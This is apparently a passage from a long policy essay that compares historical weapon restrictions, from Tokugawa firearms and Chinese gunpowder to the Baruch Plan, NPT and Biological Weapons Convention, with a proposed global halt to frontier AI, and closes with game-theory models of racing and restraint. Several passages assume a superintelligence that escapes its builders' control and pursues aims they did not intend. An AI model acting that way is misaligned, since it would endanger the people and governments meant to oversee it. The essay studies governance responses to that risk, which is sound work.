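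The actual history of Tokugawa Japan therefore resembles a halt to frontier AI more closely than Perrin's account does. People kept using the guns they had, and for two centuries almost nobody built better ones. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues similarly propose stopping dangerous AI advances while leaving people free to use current, safe applications. The likeness is incomplete because the shoguns never set out to ban better guns. Development stopped largely because smiths needed permission to sell and hardly anyone wanted a new weapon.

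### Why the restrictions lasted

The Tokugawa had unusual means of controlling lords who had recently been fighting one another. From 1635 each lord had to spend regular periods in Edo, now Tokyo, and leave his wife and heir there as hostages. The journeys and the second household used up money he might have spent on weapons. Guards at checkpoints on the roads into Edo searched travellers for guns.

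Having few gunmaking centres also made restriction easier. The government paid the Nagahama smiths a stipend whether or not they made anything, so they would not need to look for other customers. It also expelled the Portuguese in 1639 and had confined Dutch and Chinese traders to Nagasaki by 1641, which left the lords with no easy way to buy guns abroad.

Japan also had no foreign enemy. After its troops left Korea in 1598, it fought no major foreign war until the nineteenth century, and it had no serious civil war after a rebellion in 1637–38. This peace probably mattered most, because enforcement was often lax. The government issued a licensing order in 1661 and had to repeat it in 1675, and many lords obeyed such orders only for show. Rules this easy to break would hardly have lasted if the lords had expected to fight. The outcome fits Hoffman's tournament model, in which a ruler without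 a rival has no reason to pay for better guns.

Supporters of a halt can still draw on this case, because lords who had been enemies for generations accepted limits that bound them all. This mutual restraint depended on an overlord who could punish any of them. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 1)* concludes that nobody can copy the shoguns' method without a world state, though its author finds the story encouraging.

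### The return of foreign warships

Britain's defeat of China in 1842 alarmed Japanese officials, and in July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived near Edo with four American warships to demand that Japan open its ports. The shogunate quickly reversed its policy. According to Hoya, a historian at the University of Tokyo, it planned in 1855 to make 10,000 guns at a new armoury, and gunnery teachers under contract produced 8,000 in 1861.

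Most of these followed a Dutch design of 1845 that was already becoming outdated. Armies abroad were switching to rifles, whose grooved barrels make a bullet spin and fly straight. Hoya cites a shooting trial in which twenty men fired ten rounds each at a target six feet high and twenty feet wide. At 400 yards they hit it 9 times out of 200 with smooth-barrelled muskets and 105 times with Minié rifles. In 1865 the southern domain of Satsuma held a contest at 200 yards. Its matchlock experts mostly missed a small metal target, and their few hits barely marked it. An eleven-year-old boy with an American breech-loading rifle sent every bullet halfway through the metal.

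Japan caught up by buying guns. The shogunate could not afford to rearm the country alone, so it had to let the domains arm themselves. Satsuma bought about 6,600 guns through Nagasaki around 1867 and 1868, according to Hoya's list. Satsuma and its ally Chōshū then used their new rifle units to overthrow the shogunate in the war of 1868–69. *Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition* (2024) also argues that new weapons and army reforms hastened the shogunate's collapse.

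Japan's firearm restrictions lasted about two and a half centuries, until a well-armed rival arrived. This does little to support the view that the United States or China could safely stop AI development alone, because each already has a rival close behind it or ahead of it. Japan's experience also counts against the slogan that a country which falls behind in weapons is lost. Japan had to sign unequal trade treaties but kept its independence, and the rulers who had imposed the restrictions lost the most.

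### Control of gunpowder at its source

Chinese governments tried for much longer than the shoguns to keep gunpowder out of other people's hands. Typical gunpowder is about three-quarters saltpetre, a salt that forms where dung and other organic matter decay in the soil. The rest is sulphur and charcoal, which anyone can make. In 1067 the Song court banned private trade in saltpetre and sulphur and moved to make gunpowder production a state monopoly.

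The monopoly did not keep the weapon from the Song's enemies for long. The Jurchen, a people from the north-east, captured the Song capital and its craftsmen in 1127, and in 1221 they attacked Song cities with iron bombs. The Mongols acquired gunpowder weapons from both the Jurchen and the Song.

The Ming dynasty also reserved firearms for the state, and it too failed to stop them spreading abroad. *Chinese Military Technology and Dai Viet* (Sun, 2003) examines how guns reached Dai Viet, a kingdom in what is now northern Vietnam. Between 1361 and 1390, its southern neighbour Champa invaded it about ten times and took its capital three times. In 1390 Vietnamese gunners killed the Cham king with a volley during a naval battle, and his army fled. Sun thinks the guns probably came from Ming traders or deserters, no more than 22 years after the dynasty began. No document records how the Vietnamese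 obtained them, but in 1444 a Chinese minister of war complained that smugglers on the south-western frontier were selling weapons and teaching people there to make them.

As with the Mamluks, guns were only part of the explanation. A Cham officer had defected and pointed out the king's ship among several hundred. Sun still argues that without the guns the victory and the survival of the Vietnamese state would have been very uncertain, and that Chinese-derived firearms later helped Dai Viet conquer the Cham capital in 1471.

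In the 1370s a Korean official named Choe Mu-seon similarly learned from a Chinese merchant how to refine saltpetre, the key ingredient of gunpowder. In 1377 the Korean court opened an office to make gunpowder weapons.

Inside China, the Ming monopoly on firearms worked better, for roughly 150 years. Yang's thesis on Western firearms in Ming China, *The monkey and the bird gun*, dates the monopoly's problems from 1517, when foreign guns began to reach private people on the south-east coast. Some of them came to know more about the new weapons than the court's own specialists. Officials therefore proposed that the state employ these private experts, but had to argue against long-standing rules that kept private individuals away from firearms.

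Chinese rulers never gave up gunpowder themselves. They wanted the best guns for their own armies and tried to deny them to subjects and neighbours, so their policy was closer to an export control than to a halt. A version of the gunpowder argument that circulates online wrongly treats these controls as a ban that left China helpless in the Opium Wars.

Saltpetre later gave some European governments leverage. During a quarrel with the United States in late 1861, Britain stopped exports of saltpetre, which American powder makers bought mostly from British India. The United States gave way within weeks, but Britain was also sending troops to Canada, so nobody can say how much the embargo contributed. Over longer periods, determined states found other supplies. English officials dug up the floors of stables and dovecotes, and France expanded its domestic production after losing access to Indian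 saltpetre. When the British navy cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates in 1914, German factories made nitrates using nitrogen from the air, and the war went on for four years.

### Gunpowder and AI compared

| Feature | Gunpowder | AI | Effect on a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | Many. Smiths copied guns within two years, and most countries could make some saltpetre | A handful of companies make the most advanced chips | Easier |
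| Concealment | Easy for a few guns, harder for an army's supply | Hard for a large training run, easy for a copied model or a new method | Easier while training needs many chips |
| Speed of improvement | Slow, over decades | Fast, over months | Harder |
| Civilian value | Modest: hunting, crop protection, mining | Very large | Harder, less so if people keep existing models |
| Danger to the owner | Limited: burst barrels, armed subjects | Possibly total, if superintelligence escapes control | Easier if governments believe it |
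| Catching up late | Usually possible by buying or copying | Possible so far, perhaps impossible after superintelligence | Harder |

The speed of AI progress makes cheating on a halt more tempting. A Japanese lord who secretly made guns in 1700 would have had more guns than his neighbours, but hardly better ones. A country that secretly continued AI development for a year while others stopped might end up with a system well beyond theirs. The others would need to discover the violation within months, while the shoguns could have taken years.

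Fast progress could also leave a latecomer unable to catch up. Japan could wait until 1853 because foreign merchants were willing to sell it modern rifles and because its rivals' lead, though large, did not let them dictate everything. The first country to control a superintelligence might be able to prevent others from building one. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* describes such a system as a threat to the power of everyone not developing it. A government that believes this will fear being cheated more than any shogun did, even if today's leading developer is only slightly ahead.

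Civilian value also makes AI harder to restrict than firearms were. Few people in Tokugawa Japan grew poorer because nobody improved the matchlock, whereas companies and their customers expect a great deal from better AI. They would lose less under a narrower halt. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes closing off superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most mental work) and building other kinds of AI instead. The Japanese licences made a comparable distinction by letting farmers shoot boar but not people. That was easier to police because villages could see what their neighbours were shooting at, while the same advance in AI may improve both a medical model and a weapon.

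Secrecy is a common reason for pessimism about restricting AI. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* asks whether Washington would accept a freeze if it could not confirm that Beijing was honouring it. *What If Anthropic Is Right* adds that a breakthrough may be new software running on existing hardware. Both concerns are reasonable, but new software still needs hardware, and frontier training needs a great many chips.

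### Chips as a scarce ingredient

Chips are the nearest equivalent of saltpetre for controlling AI at its source, and they offer a much better chokepoint than any ruler had in the age of gunpowder. Saltpetre forms wherever animals live, and a family could produce some with a shovel and a boiling pan. Advanced chips come from a few large factories, and a single Dutch company makes the most advanced machines that print their circuits. A government that wanted its own supply would need years and a great deal of money, and other governments would notice.

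Guns also last much longer than AI chips, which soon break down or become obsolete. A matchlock from 1600 still fired in 1800, so the shoguns could never get rid of the old stock by limiting new production. If factories stopped making AI chips, the world's capacity to train large models would shrink over the following years, although the chips already in data centres would be enough for many training runs in the meantime.

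The history of saltpetre suggests one way control of chips could still fail, which is substitution. Germany's chemists found another source of nitrates under the pressure of war, and a country without access to foreign chips has a strong reason to develop its own or to train models with fewer of them. If new methods allowed someone to train a dangerous system on a few hundred ordinary computers, inspectors would have to watch offices, homes and game consoles as well as data centres. Few people would accept that, and it might not work. Chip scarcity therefore helps enforcement only temporarily, and a halt that relied on it would also have to restrict research into training methods that need fewer chips.

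The other difficulty is political. Countries that controlled saltpetre used that control against their enemies, and the United States and its allies, which control most of the chip supply chain, are tempted to do the same. Denying chips to China can slow it down, but does nothing to stop American companies and gives China a reason to build a supply that nobody else can cut off. A mutual halt would require the countries that control the supply to limit themselves too. The shoguns did not face this problem, because no lord in Japan was strong enough to demand limits on the shogun's own guns.

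### A weapon that could harm its builder

A gun that works as intended is dangerous to the person in front of it. Early cannon sometimes burst, and one killed King James II of Scotland in 1460, but his kingdom survived and kept using cannon. *The Selfish Moratorium* makes the same point about the atomic bomb, whose builders understood how it worked and expected it to devastate only the target. Much like Yudkowsky and Soares, the essay argues that superintelligence is different, because a technically successful project can still endanger its creators if the system pursues aims they did not intend.

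If that is right, the gunpowder analogy fails on its most important point. The Mamluks and the Māori tribes without guns needed them because their enemies benefited from having them. A country has no such reason to copy a rival whose new weapon is about to kill them both, but it has a very strong reason to stop that rival.

Japan provides some evidence that rulers need not be altruistic to restrict a weapon they consider dangerous to themselves. The shoguns limited guns because rebellious lords, bandits and unemployed warriors might have turned them against the government. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* also presents the samurai as self-interested, describing them as "a haughty warrior caste aghast at poor people killing their social betters".

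But the shoguns had seen what armed lords could do during a century of civil war, whereas the danger from superintelligence is a prediction that many experts dispute. The first clear proof of it might come too late to act on. The shoguns also kept guns for themselves, and a government could likewise decide that uncontrolled AI is a threat only when others build it, and trust its own engineers to do better.

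That attitude can turn the danger into a reason for racing. A leader who thinks somebody will build superintelligence anyway, and that a careless rival would kill everyone, may conclude that it is safest to build it first. Sultans had no such reason to race for cannon, because a neighbour's badly made cannon did not threaten them. The claim that AI endangers its builder therefore makes a halt more likely only if leaders also believe they can stop others from building it.

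A builder could be in danger even if its system stayed under control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that destabilising advances in AI could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. They expect rivals to sabotage a state's attempt to dominate the world through AI, and they propose a system of deterrence based on this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* cautions that the scheme depends on several assumptions. One is surely that rivals can detect the project in time. A builder that can keep its work secret therefore avoids this kind of danger, though it could still lose control of its system.

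## Weapons and technologies that states have limited

Tokugawa Japan is a single, unusual case. To find out when restraint works, researchers compare many attempts. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), by Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covers attempts at restraint from ancient rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They updated the argument in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

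### Why some limits hold

Lamberth and Scharre ask whether states wanted each limit and whether they could make it work. How much states want a limit depends on how useful the weapon is in war, weighed against how horrible it seems, whether because of cruel wounds, harm to civilians or danger to the political order. Usefulness counts most. Almost every state has renounced chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers keep nuclear weapons, which cause far more suffering, because nothing else does the same job. Usefulness is not always decisive, though, since most armies do without gas even though the threat of it alone forces an enemy to fight in masks, which make it hard to see, breathe and aim.

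A limit's success depends first on how clear it is. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany never used gas against each other's troops, but their restraint over bombing broke down because it allowed some targets and excluded others. In August 1940 German aircraft hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in response, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz. States must also be able to obey the limit. Maritime law required submarines to surface and give warning before sinking a merchant ship, which exposed them to fire from armed merchant crews.

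Agreements are easier when few countries have to join. The United States and the Soviet Union kept complicated rules on missiles, partly because only two governments had to agree and partly because the rules applied in peacetime. Some of those treaties collapsed once other countries mattered more. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because of missiles in North Korea and Iran. The United States and Russia both complained that their treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which Russia also violated, did not bind China.

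Which countries join a ban also matters. More than a hundred have accepted the ban on cluster munitions, but the United States, Russia and China have not, and *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) notes that Russia and Ukraine have both used them. The paper still recommends the same method for autonomous weapons, in which a coalition of willing states sets a deadline and allows no vetoes, because the ban has made using cluster munitions more embarrassing. Such embarrassment would do little to bring about a global halt to AI development if the countries that train frontier AI did not join.

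Finally, governments need to know whether others are complying, and they can sometimes find out without inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite, and the naval treaty of 1922 had no verification provision, perhaps because a battleship under construction is hard to hide.

The legal form of an agreement seems to matter very little. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare." This supports the advice against stopping AI development alone. It also explains how mutual restraint can last without a world government, since each side fears that the other will respond in kind. With AI, responding in kind would mean restarting development, and that threat deters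 a state from cheating only if it expects the others to notice before it is far ahead.

### How AI compares

Lamberth and Scharre mostly discuss military uses of AI, such as autonomous vehicles, and think banning all of them would be unworkable. A global halt would instead restrict the training of frontier AI, and applying their factors to such a restriction gives a somewhat different result.

| Factor | Military uses, according to Lamberth and Scharre | Training of frontier AI |
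|---|---|---|
| Military value | High in the eyes of armed forces, though perhaps exaggerated | At least as high |
| Horror | Unclear until armies use it | Extreme if superintelligence escapes control, but unproven |
| Clear line | Poor. "No AI" would be like "no industrialization" | Better. A treaty could cap training compute |
| Verification | Poor. Software is invisible from outside, and its owner can change it after an inspection | Better while training needs thousands of advanced chips |
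| Number of parties | Many | Few at present |

A fixed cap on training compute would become less effective as training became more efficient. According to Lamberth and Scharre, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. If frontier training improved at that rate, a developer could train an equally capable model after three years with a sixteenth of the compute, and the cap would permit a model it had once prevented. Governments made a comparable mistake in 1899, when they banned only projectiles that spread poison gas. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres and claimed to have complied with the ban.

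For this reason CNAS favours early bans that specify a weapon's purpose rather than its technical details, as the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people does. A ban on building superintelligence would also specify a purpose, but inspectors cannot measure purpose, so a treaty would probably also need a compute cap and someone with the authority to lower it.

One advantage of banning a weapon early is that armies do not yet depend on it. That is only partly true of AI, since the Pentagon already uses it to process information about targets, but a halt to development would leave those systems in place.

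Péczeli (2024) is more doubtful about such limits. She thinks arms control can help manage competition in emerging technologies, including AI, but cannot limit their development. The recent record on inspections supports her view. Wan and colleagues classified 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent have no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

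Wan and colleagues think inspections require some trust between adversaries when each feels highly vulnerable to the other. Their count cannot establish this, because they classified agreements by how states designed them, not by whether states obeyed them. Armies have generally obeyed the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, for example, although nobody inspects their ammunition.

### Technologies that governments dropped

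Governments also abandon technologies without a treaty. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collects cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a technology that many of their contemporaries thought inevitable. States started or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, planned a weapon about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. A Soviet committee ended OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network.

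Maas warns that such cases are easy to overlook because people remember the weapons that appeared and the treaties that failed, and pay little attention to weapons that nobody built. When historians do notice one, they may assume that it could never have worked and that governments would otherwise have raced to build it. He concludes that people underestimate how often restraint happens. However, his own list overstates restraint in at least one case, since it includes a 250-year firearms ban in Tokugawa Japan that never existed.

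A sceptic can reply that governments dropped most of these technologies because they were of little use. Radiological weapons fit that explanation well. According to the Middlebury Institute, three countries tested them repeatedly and then decided not to deploy them. *Death Dust*, by Potter, Bidgood and colleagues, describes how the United States, Russia and Britain came to see them as a means of disruption rather than mass destruction, and so not worth pursuing.

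Teller's bomb was far larger than any target required, and the atomic aircraft was also more than the military needed. The United States spent about fifteen years and a billion dollars on a bomber meant to stay in the air for days on a nuclear reactor, until President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. The shielding for the crew was extremely heavy, and a crash would have spread radioactive debris. By 1961, ordinary bombers could refuel in flight and long-range missiles were entering service, so the air force no longer needed the aircraft.

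Maas's list includes an AI project. In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended a ten-year effort to develop "machines that think", which had produced much less than its planners hoped, and moved the money to more practical computing. Others later pursued the same goal with better methods and faster chips, so a government that drops a disappointing technology does not necessarily end its development.

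AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* tries to exclude useless technologies by looking for cases in which someone could expect substantial value from a technology but held back over harms that would not directly affect them. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives the example of geoengineering, or deliberate intervention in the climate to counter global warming, and estimates the value forgone at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. That value would be spread across the world, and most of it lies in the future, whereas an AI company can collect revenue from its next model within months. However, people who hold back from geoengineering do so mainly for the sake of others, while people who fear superintelligence also have a selfish reason to stop.

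Maas does not expect restraint over AI to be easy. Governments more easily dropped projects that took years to yield anything profitable, that a single institution controlled, or that the public disliked. But AI developers can sell each model as they work toward more advanced ones, and several developers compete.

### The Baruch Plan

The nearest precedent for a global halt is the attempt in 1946 to put atomic energy under international control before a second country had the bomb. Advisers to the US State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, set out the original plan in the Acheson–Lilienthal report. They doubted that inspectors could police national uranium mines and reactors, because the same plants could serve a power station or a bomb, and inspectors would have to guess which the owner intended.

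They proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and all the dangerous plants, leaving only the harmless activities to individual countries. Anyone else who mined uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever their reason. The authority would also distribute its plants among many countries. A government that seized the plants on its soil would still need perhaps a year to make bombs, which would give other countries time to respond. Arms controllers now call this interval the breakout time.

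President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added a demand for swift punishment of violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile once the controls were working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. All countries would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, and talks about controls would follow, with the veto intact.

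Each side wanted the other to give up its advantage first. Under Baruch's timetable, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreign inspectors while the United States still had its roughly nine bombs. Under Gromyko's timetable, the United States would have destroyed those bombs without being able to check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. At the end of December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

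Historians disagree about whether any version of the plan could have succeeded. Some think Stalin may never have considered stopping, since he had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and had spies inside the American project. Others put more blame on Baruch's attack on the veto and on the two atomic bombs that the US Navy exploded at Bikini in the month after his speech.

The bomb comes closest in military value to what many people expect of advanced AI. Its civilian value was speculative because no nuclear power station existed yet. The plan required the United States to give up a weapon it had already used and was beginning to rely on, and the Soviet Union to give up one it badly wanted. Its failure is therefore serious evidence for the view that rivals cannot stop together. The plan failed much as that view predicts, through mistrust over who would disarm first.

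The circumstances differed from those of AI today. In 1946 only the United States had nuclear weapons, while both the United States and China can now train advanced models. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union then had satellites that could observe the other's territory. They reached their main agreements later, when both had large arsenals and could monitor each other by satellite.

The mood of 1946 may be hard to repeat, however. An analysis in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* suggests that governments took such a radical plan seriously because the technology was spectacularly disruptive and there was a sense of crisis in world politics. The bomb had also destroyed two cities before the talks began.

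### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, recognised five nuclear states: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections of their nuclear plants. In return they could have civilian nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

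When the treaty opened for signature in 1968, those five had tested a bomb and Israel had probably assembled its first. India, Pakistan and North Korea have since built their own, so nine countries have nuclear weapons today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea withdrew in 2003 after cheating as a member. South Africa built six bombs in secret and dismantled them around 1990, before it joined.

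These numbers may overstate the treaty's effect. Countries that did not want the bomb were the most willing to sign, so members might have stayed non-nuclear without the treaty. The United States had promised to protect West Germany and Japan, and it put pressure on allies that wavered. It made South Korea abandon a weapons programme in the 1970s by threatening the two countries' security and economic ties, and it shut down work in Taiwan in the 1970s and again in 1988. The historian Francis Gavin treats the treaty as one of several tools in a long American effort to stop the bomb from spreading.

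Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to control for the kinds of countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and still found that membership made a country less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. American protection also cannot explain every case, since Sweden and Egypt gave up their ambitions without a formal guarantee. The effects of the treaty and of American influence partly overlap, because inspectors' reports gave the United States evidence to act on, and a country that had signed was easier to accuse. A halt to AI could likewise combine a treaty with great-power pressure on smaller countries. But neither the United States nor China could use protection or threats to make the other comply, as the United States did with Taiwan.

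Nuclear weapons were at least as valuable to an army as AI is today, but they had no commercial value, and the treaty let its members keep the profitable part of the technology. With frontier AI, the commercial and military value often comes from the same model. Most members of the treaty gave up only the option of building nuclear weapons. Besides South Africa, the exceptions are Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which returned Soviet warheads to Russia in the 1990s. Ukraine never had the means to launch its warheads, but since Russia's later invasions, people often cite its decision to return them as a warning against disarmament.

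Dozens of countries that could have built nuclear weapons have gone without them for decades while other countries had them. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that every capable state will pursue a decisive weapon. But the five powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty kept building nuclear weapons, and the world's stock of warheads grew to a peak of about 70,000 in 1986. The treaty is a precedent for keeping frontier AI from spreading to more countries, but a poor one for persuading the leading countries to halt.

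### The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet programme

In November 1969 President Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks, even though the United States had a working programme. His advisers considered the weapons unreliable and worried that poor countries could copy them cheaply. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Biological Weapons Convention, which followed in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons but does not provide for routine inspections.

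The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and medicines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Foreign governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

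The deception lasted for seventeen years after the convention took effect in 1975. It was hard to expose because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant use much of the same equipment. Some Soviet officials apparently believed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections nobody could prove otherwise. Governments later spent years negotiating a verification protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001. Wan and colleagues fear that states will also sign treaties on military AI that rely on voluntary reports and include no checks.

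CNAS nevertheless counts the bans on chemical and biological weapons among the most successful agreements, while acknowledging some violators. That is reasonable if success means keeping biological weapons off the battlefield. But a halt to AI would have to prevent development, which the convention failed to do in one of its two most important members.

The United States suffered no obvious military loss from stopping, because it did not depend on biological weapons. Their usefulness was uncertain, since they act slowly and can spread to the attacker's own side, and the country still had nuclear weapons. The ban also did little harm to industry because it allowed work in medicine and biotechnology to continue. AI is expected to be much more useful and profitable. If a country honored a halt for seventeen years while a rival secretly built better AI, it might have no other weapon to deter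 that rival.

### Nuclear power

Restraint in civilian industries has sometimes cost a lot of money. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment or vaccine. Nuclear power is the most useful of the three to compare with AI, because it was already a large industry when some countries turned against it.

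In the early 1970s, American officials expected the United States to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it had 104 that year. Power companies cancelled more than a hundred orders, and until 2023 they completed no reactor ordered after 1973. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 hardened public opposition, but orders had already fallen as construction costs and interest rates rose and electricity demand grew more slowly than forecast. Stricter safety rules caused part of the extra cost, so the effects of public fear and economics can't be fully separated.

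Other countries rejected nuclear power more deliberately. Austria built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and in 1978 its citizens voted by 50.5 to 49.5 percent against switching it on. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987. Germany got more than a fifth of its electricity from 17 reactors in 2010. It shut eight of them after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011 and the last three in April 2023.

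Germany and Italy gave up nuclear power even though it was valuable and they already relied on it, which states rarely do with weapons. They could do so alone because a neighbour's power station is not a military threat. France still gets most of its electricity from reactors, and China has built dozens, but neither can dictate to Germany as a result. Germany could also replace nuclear power with coal, gas, wind and imported electricity. A country that stopped developing AI could still use existing models for many purposes, but they would not be enough against an enemy with much better ones.

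Nuclear power was thus expected to be highly profitable, though less so than investors expect AI to be, and it had little direct military value. Human reproductive cloning, which many countries banned after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, is an even weaker comparison because few people stood to make money from it and no army needed it.

### Selection effects in lists of bans

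An appendix to the CNAS report lists more than forty attempts at arms control and marks only about half a dozen as outright failures, with several others short-lived. These counts are a poor guide to the chance that a halt to AI would succeed, because governments seldom negotiate over limits they consider hopeless, so the list mostly omits such cases. States also gave up very little in some of the successes, such as keeping military bases off the moon and nuclear weapons off the seabed, because few of them wanted to put any there.

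The attempts are not independent either. The same two superpowers led many of the Cold War agreements, and one success made the next easier. A dozen treaties between Washington and Moscow are therefore weaker evidence about Washington and Beijing than a dozen treaties between different pairs of rivals would be.

Lists of abandoned technologies have a stronger bias because they include only cases where somebody held back. To estimate how often states forgo something valuable, a researcher would have to start with all the technologies that looked both valuable and dangerous at the time, including those that states built. The hidden cases that Maas describes would add to the known cases of restraint. But the projects that left the fewest records may also be those that governments dropped earliest and missed least, so finding more of them would not necessarily make a halt to AI seem more likely.

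South Africa's decision to give up its six nuclear bombs is still enough to disprove the claim that no state ever gives up a powerful weapon. But we cannot use these cases to estimate how likely two leading rivals would be to stop together. That would require cases in which both rivals expected a technology to be decisive in war and enormously profitable, and there are hardly any. The atomic bomb in 1946 comes closest, but it had no commercial market.

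## What game theory says about racing and restraint

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Where there is no close historical precedent, it can still show what each rival would want to do under stated assumptions. People who call restraint irrational are usually thinking of its best-known model, the prisoner's dilemma.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

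Two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In it, the police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

In the AI version of the prisoner's dilemma, a country that races while its rival holds back wins, and a country that races against a racing rival at least avoids certain defeat. Racing is the better choice either way, so both countries race, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Even a country certain that its rival would keep a promise to stop would gain by breaking its own, so trust does not help and only a penalty can change the outcome.

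In the assurance game, or stag hunt, by contrast, two hunters can bring down a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either could leave to catch a hare alone. A hunter will stay if he trusts his partner to stay, because half a stag is better than a hare, but will leave if he doubts him. The game therefore has two equilibria, both staying and both leaving, because in each case neither hunter would want to change his choice on his own. If AI development is like this, a country wants to stop as long as it is confident that its rival will stop too.

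*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence presents such a "trust dilemma". The usual case for the United States racing to build it assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. Katzke and Futerman reply that, on those assumptions, a race could provoke a great-power war or end in the loss of control over the system, so states that want to survive should prefer to cooperate.

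Distrustful governments will race in either game, so a race does not show which one they are playing. The Baruch Plan's failure over who would disarm first fits both. Public statements do not settle the question either. According to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), Amodei said in January 2026 that he, like Hassabis, would prefer a pause that every competitor joined. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma could sincerely say the same, because he also prefers everyone stopping to everyone racing. The two games differ in whether a player would keep racing once the others had stopped.

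### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two countries can each race to superintelligence or hold back. Winning is worth 10, losing is worth −5, and a catastrophe is worth −50 to both. (Hoffman's tournament model of early modern war has no such outcome, since no gun could destroy both rulers.) If both countries hold back, each gets 4. If both race and there is no catastrophe, each wins half the time and gets (10 − 5)/2 = 2.5 on average.

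Let *q* be the chance of catastrophe if one country races alone, and *p* the chance if both race and have more reason to cut corners. A country's average results are then:

- racing alone: 10(1 − *q*) − 50*q* = 10 − 60*q*
- holding back while the rival races: −5(1 − *q*) − 50*q* = −5 − 45*q*
- racing against a racing rival: 2.5(1 − *p*) − 50*p* = 2.5 − 52.5*p*

Restraint is the best reply to restraint when 10 − 60*q* is at most 4, which means *q* is at least 0.10. Three pairs of risks give three different games.

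| Chance of catastrophe | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.05, *p* = 0.10 | 4 | 7 | −2.75 | −7.25 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| *q* = 0.15, *p* = 0.20 | 4 | 1 | −8 | −11.75 | Assurance game |
| *q* = 0.20, *p* = 0.40 | 4 | −2 | −18.5 | −14 | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |

In the assurance game, a country loses 3 points by racing against a rival that holds back, and gains 3.75 by racing against one that races. It should therefore hold back only if it is more than about 56 percent sure that its rival will too. A country that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back will race, even though it would much prefer that neither did.

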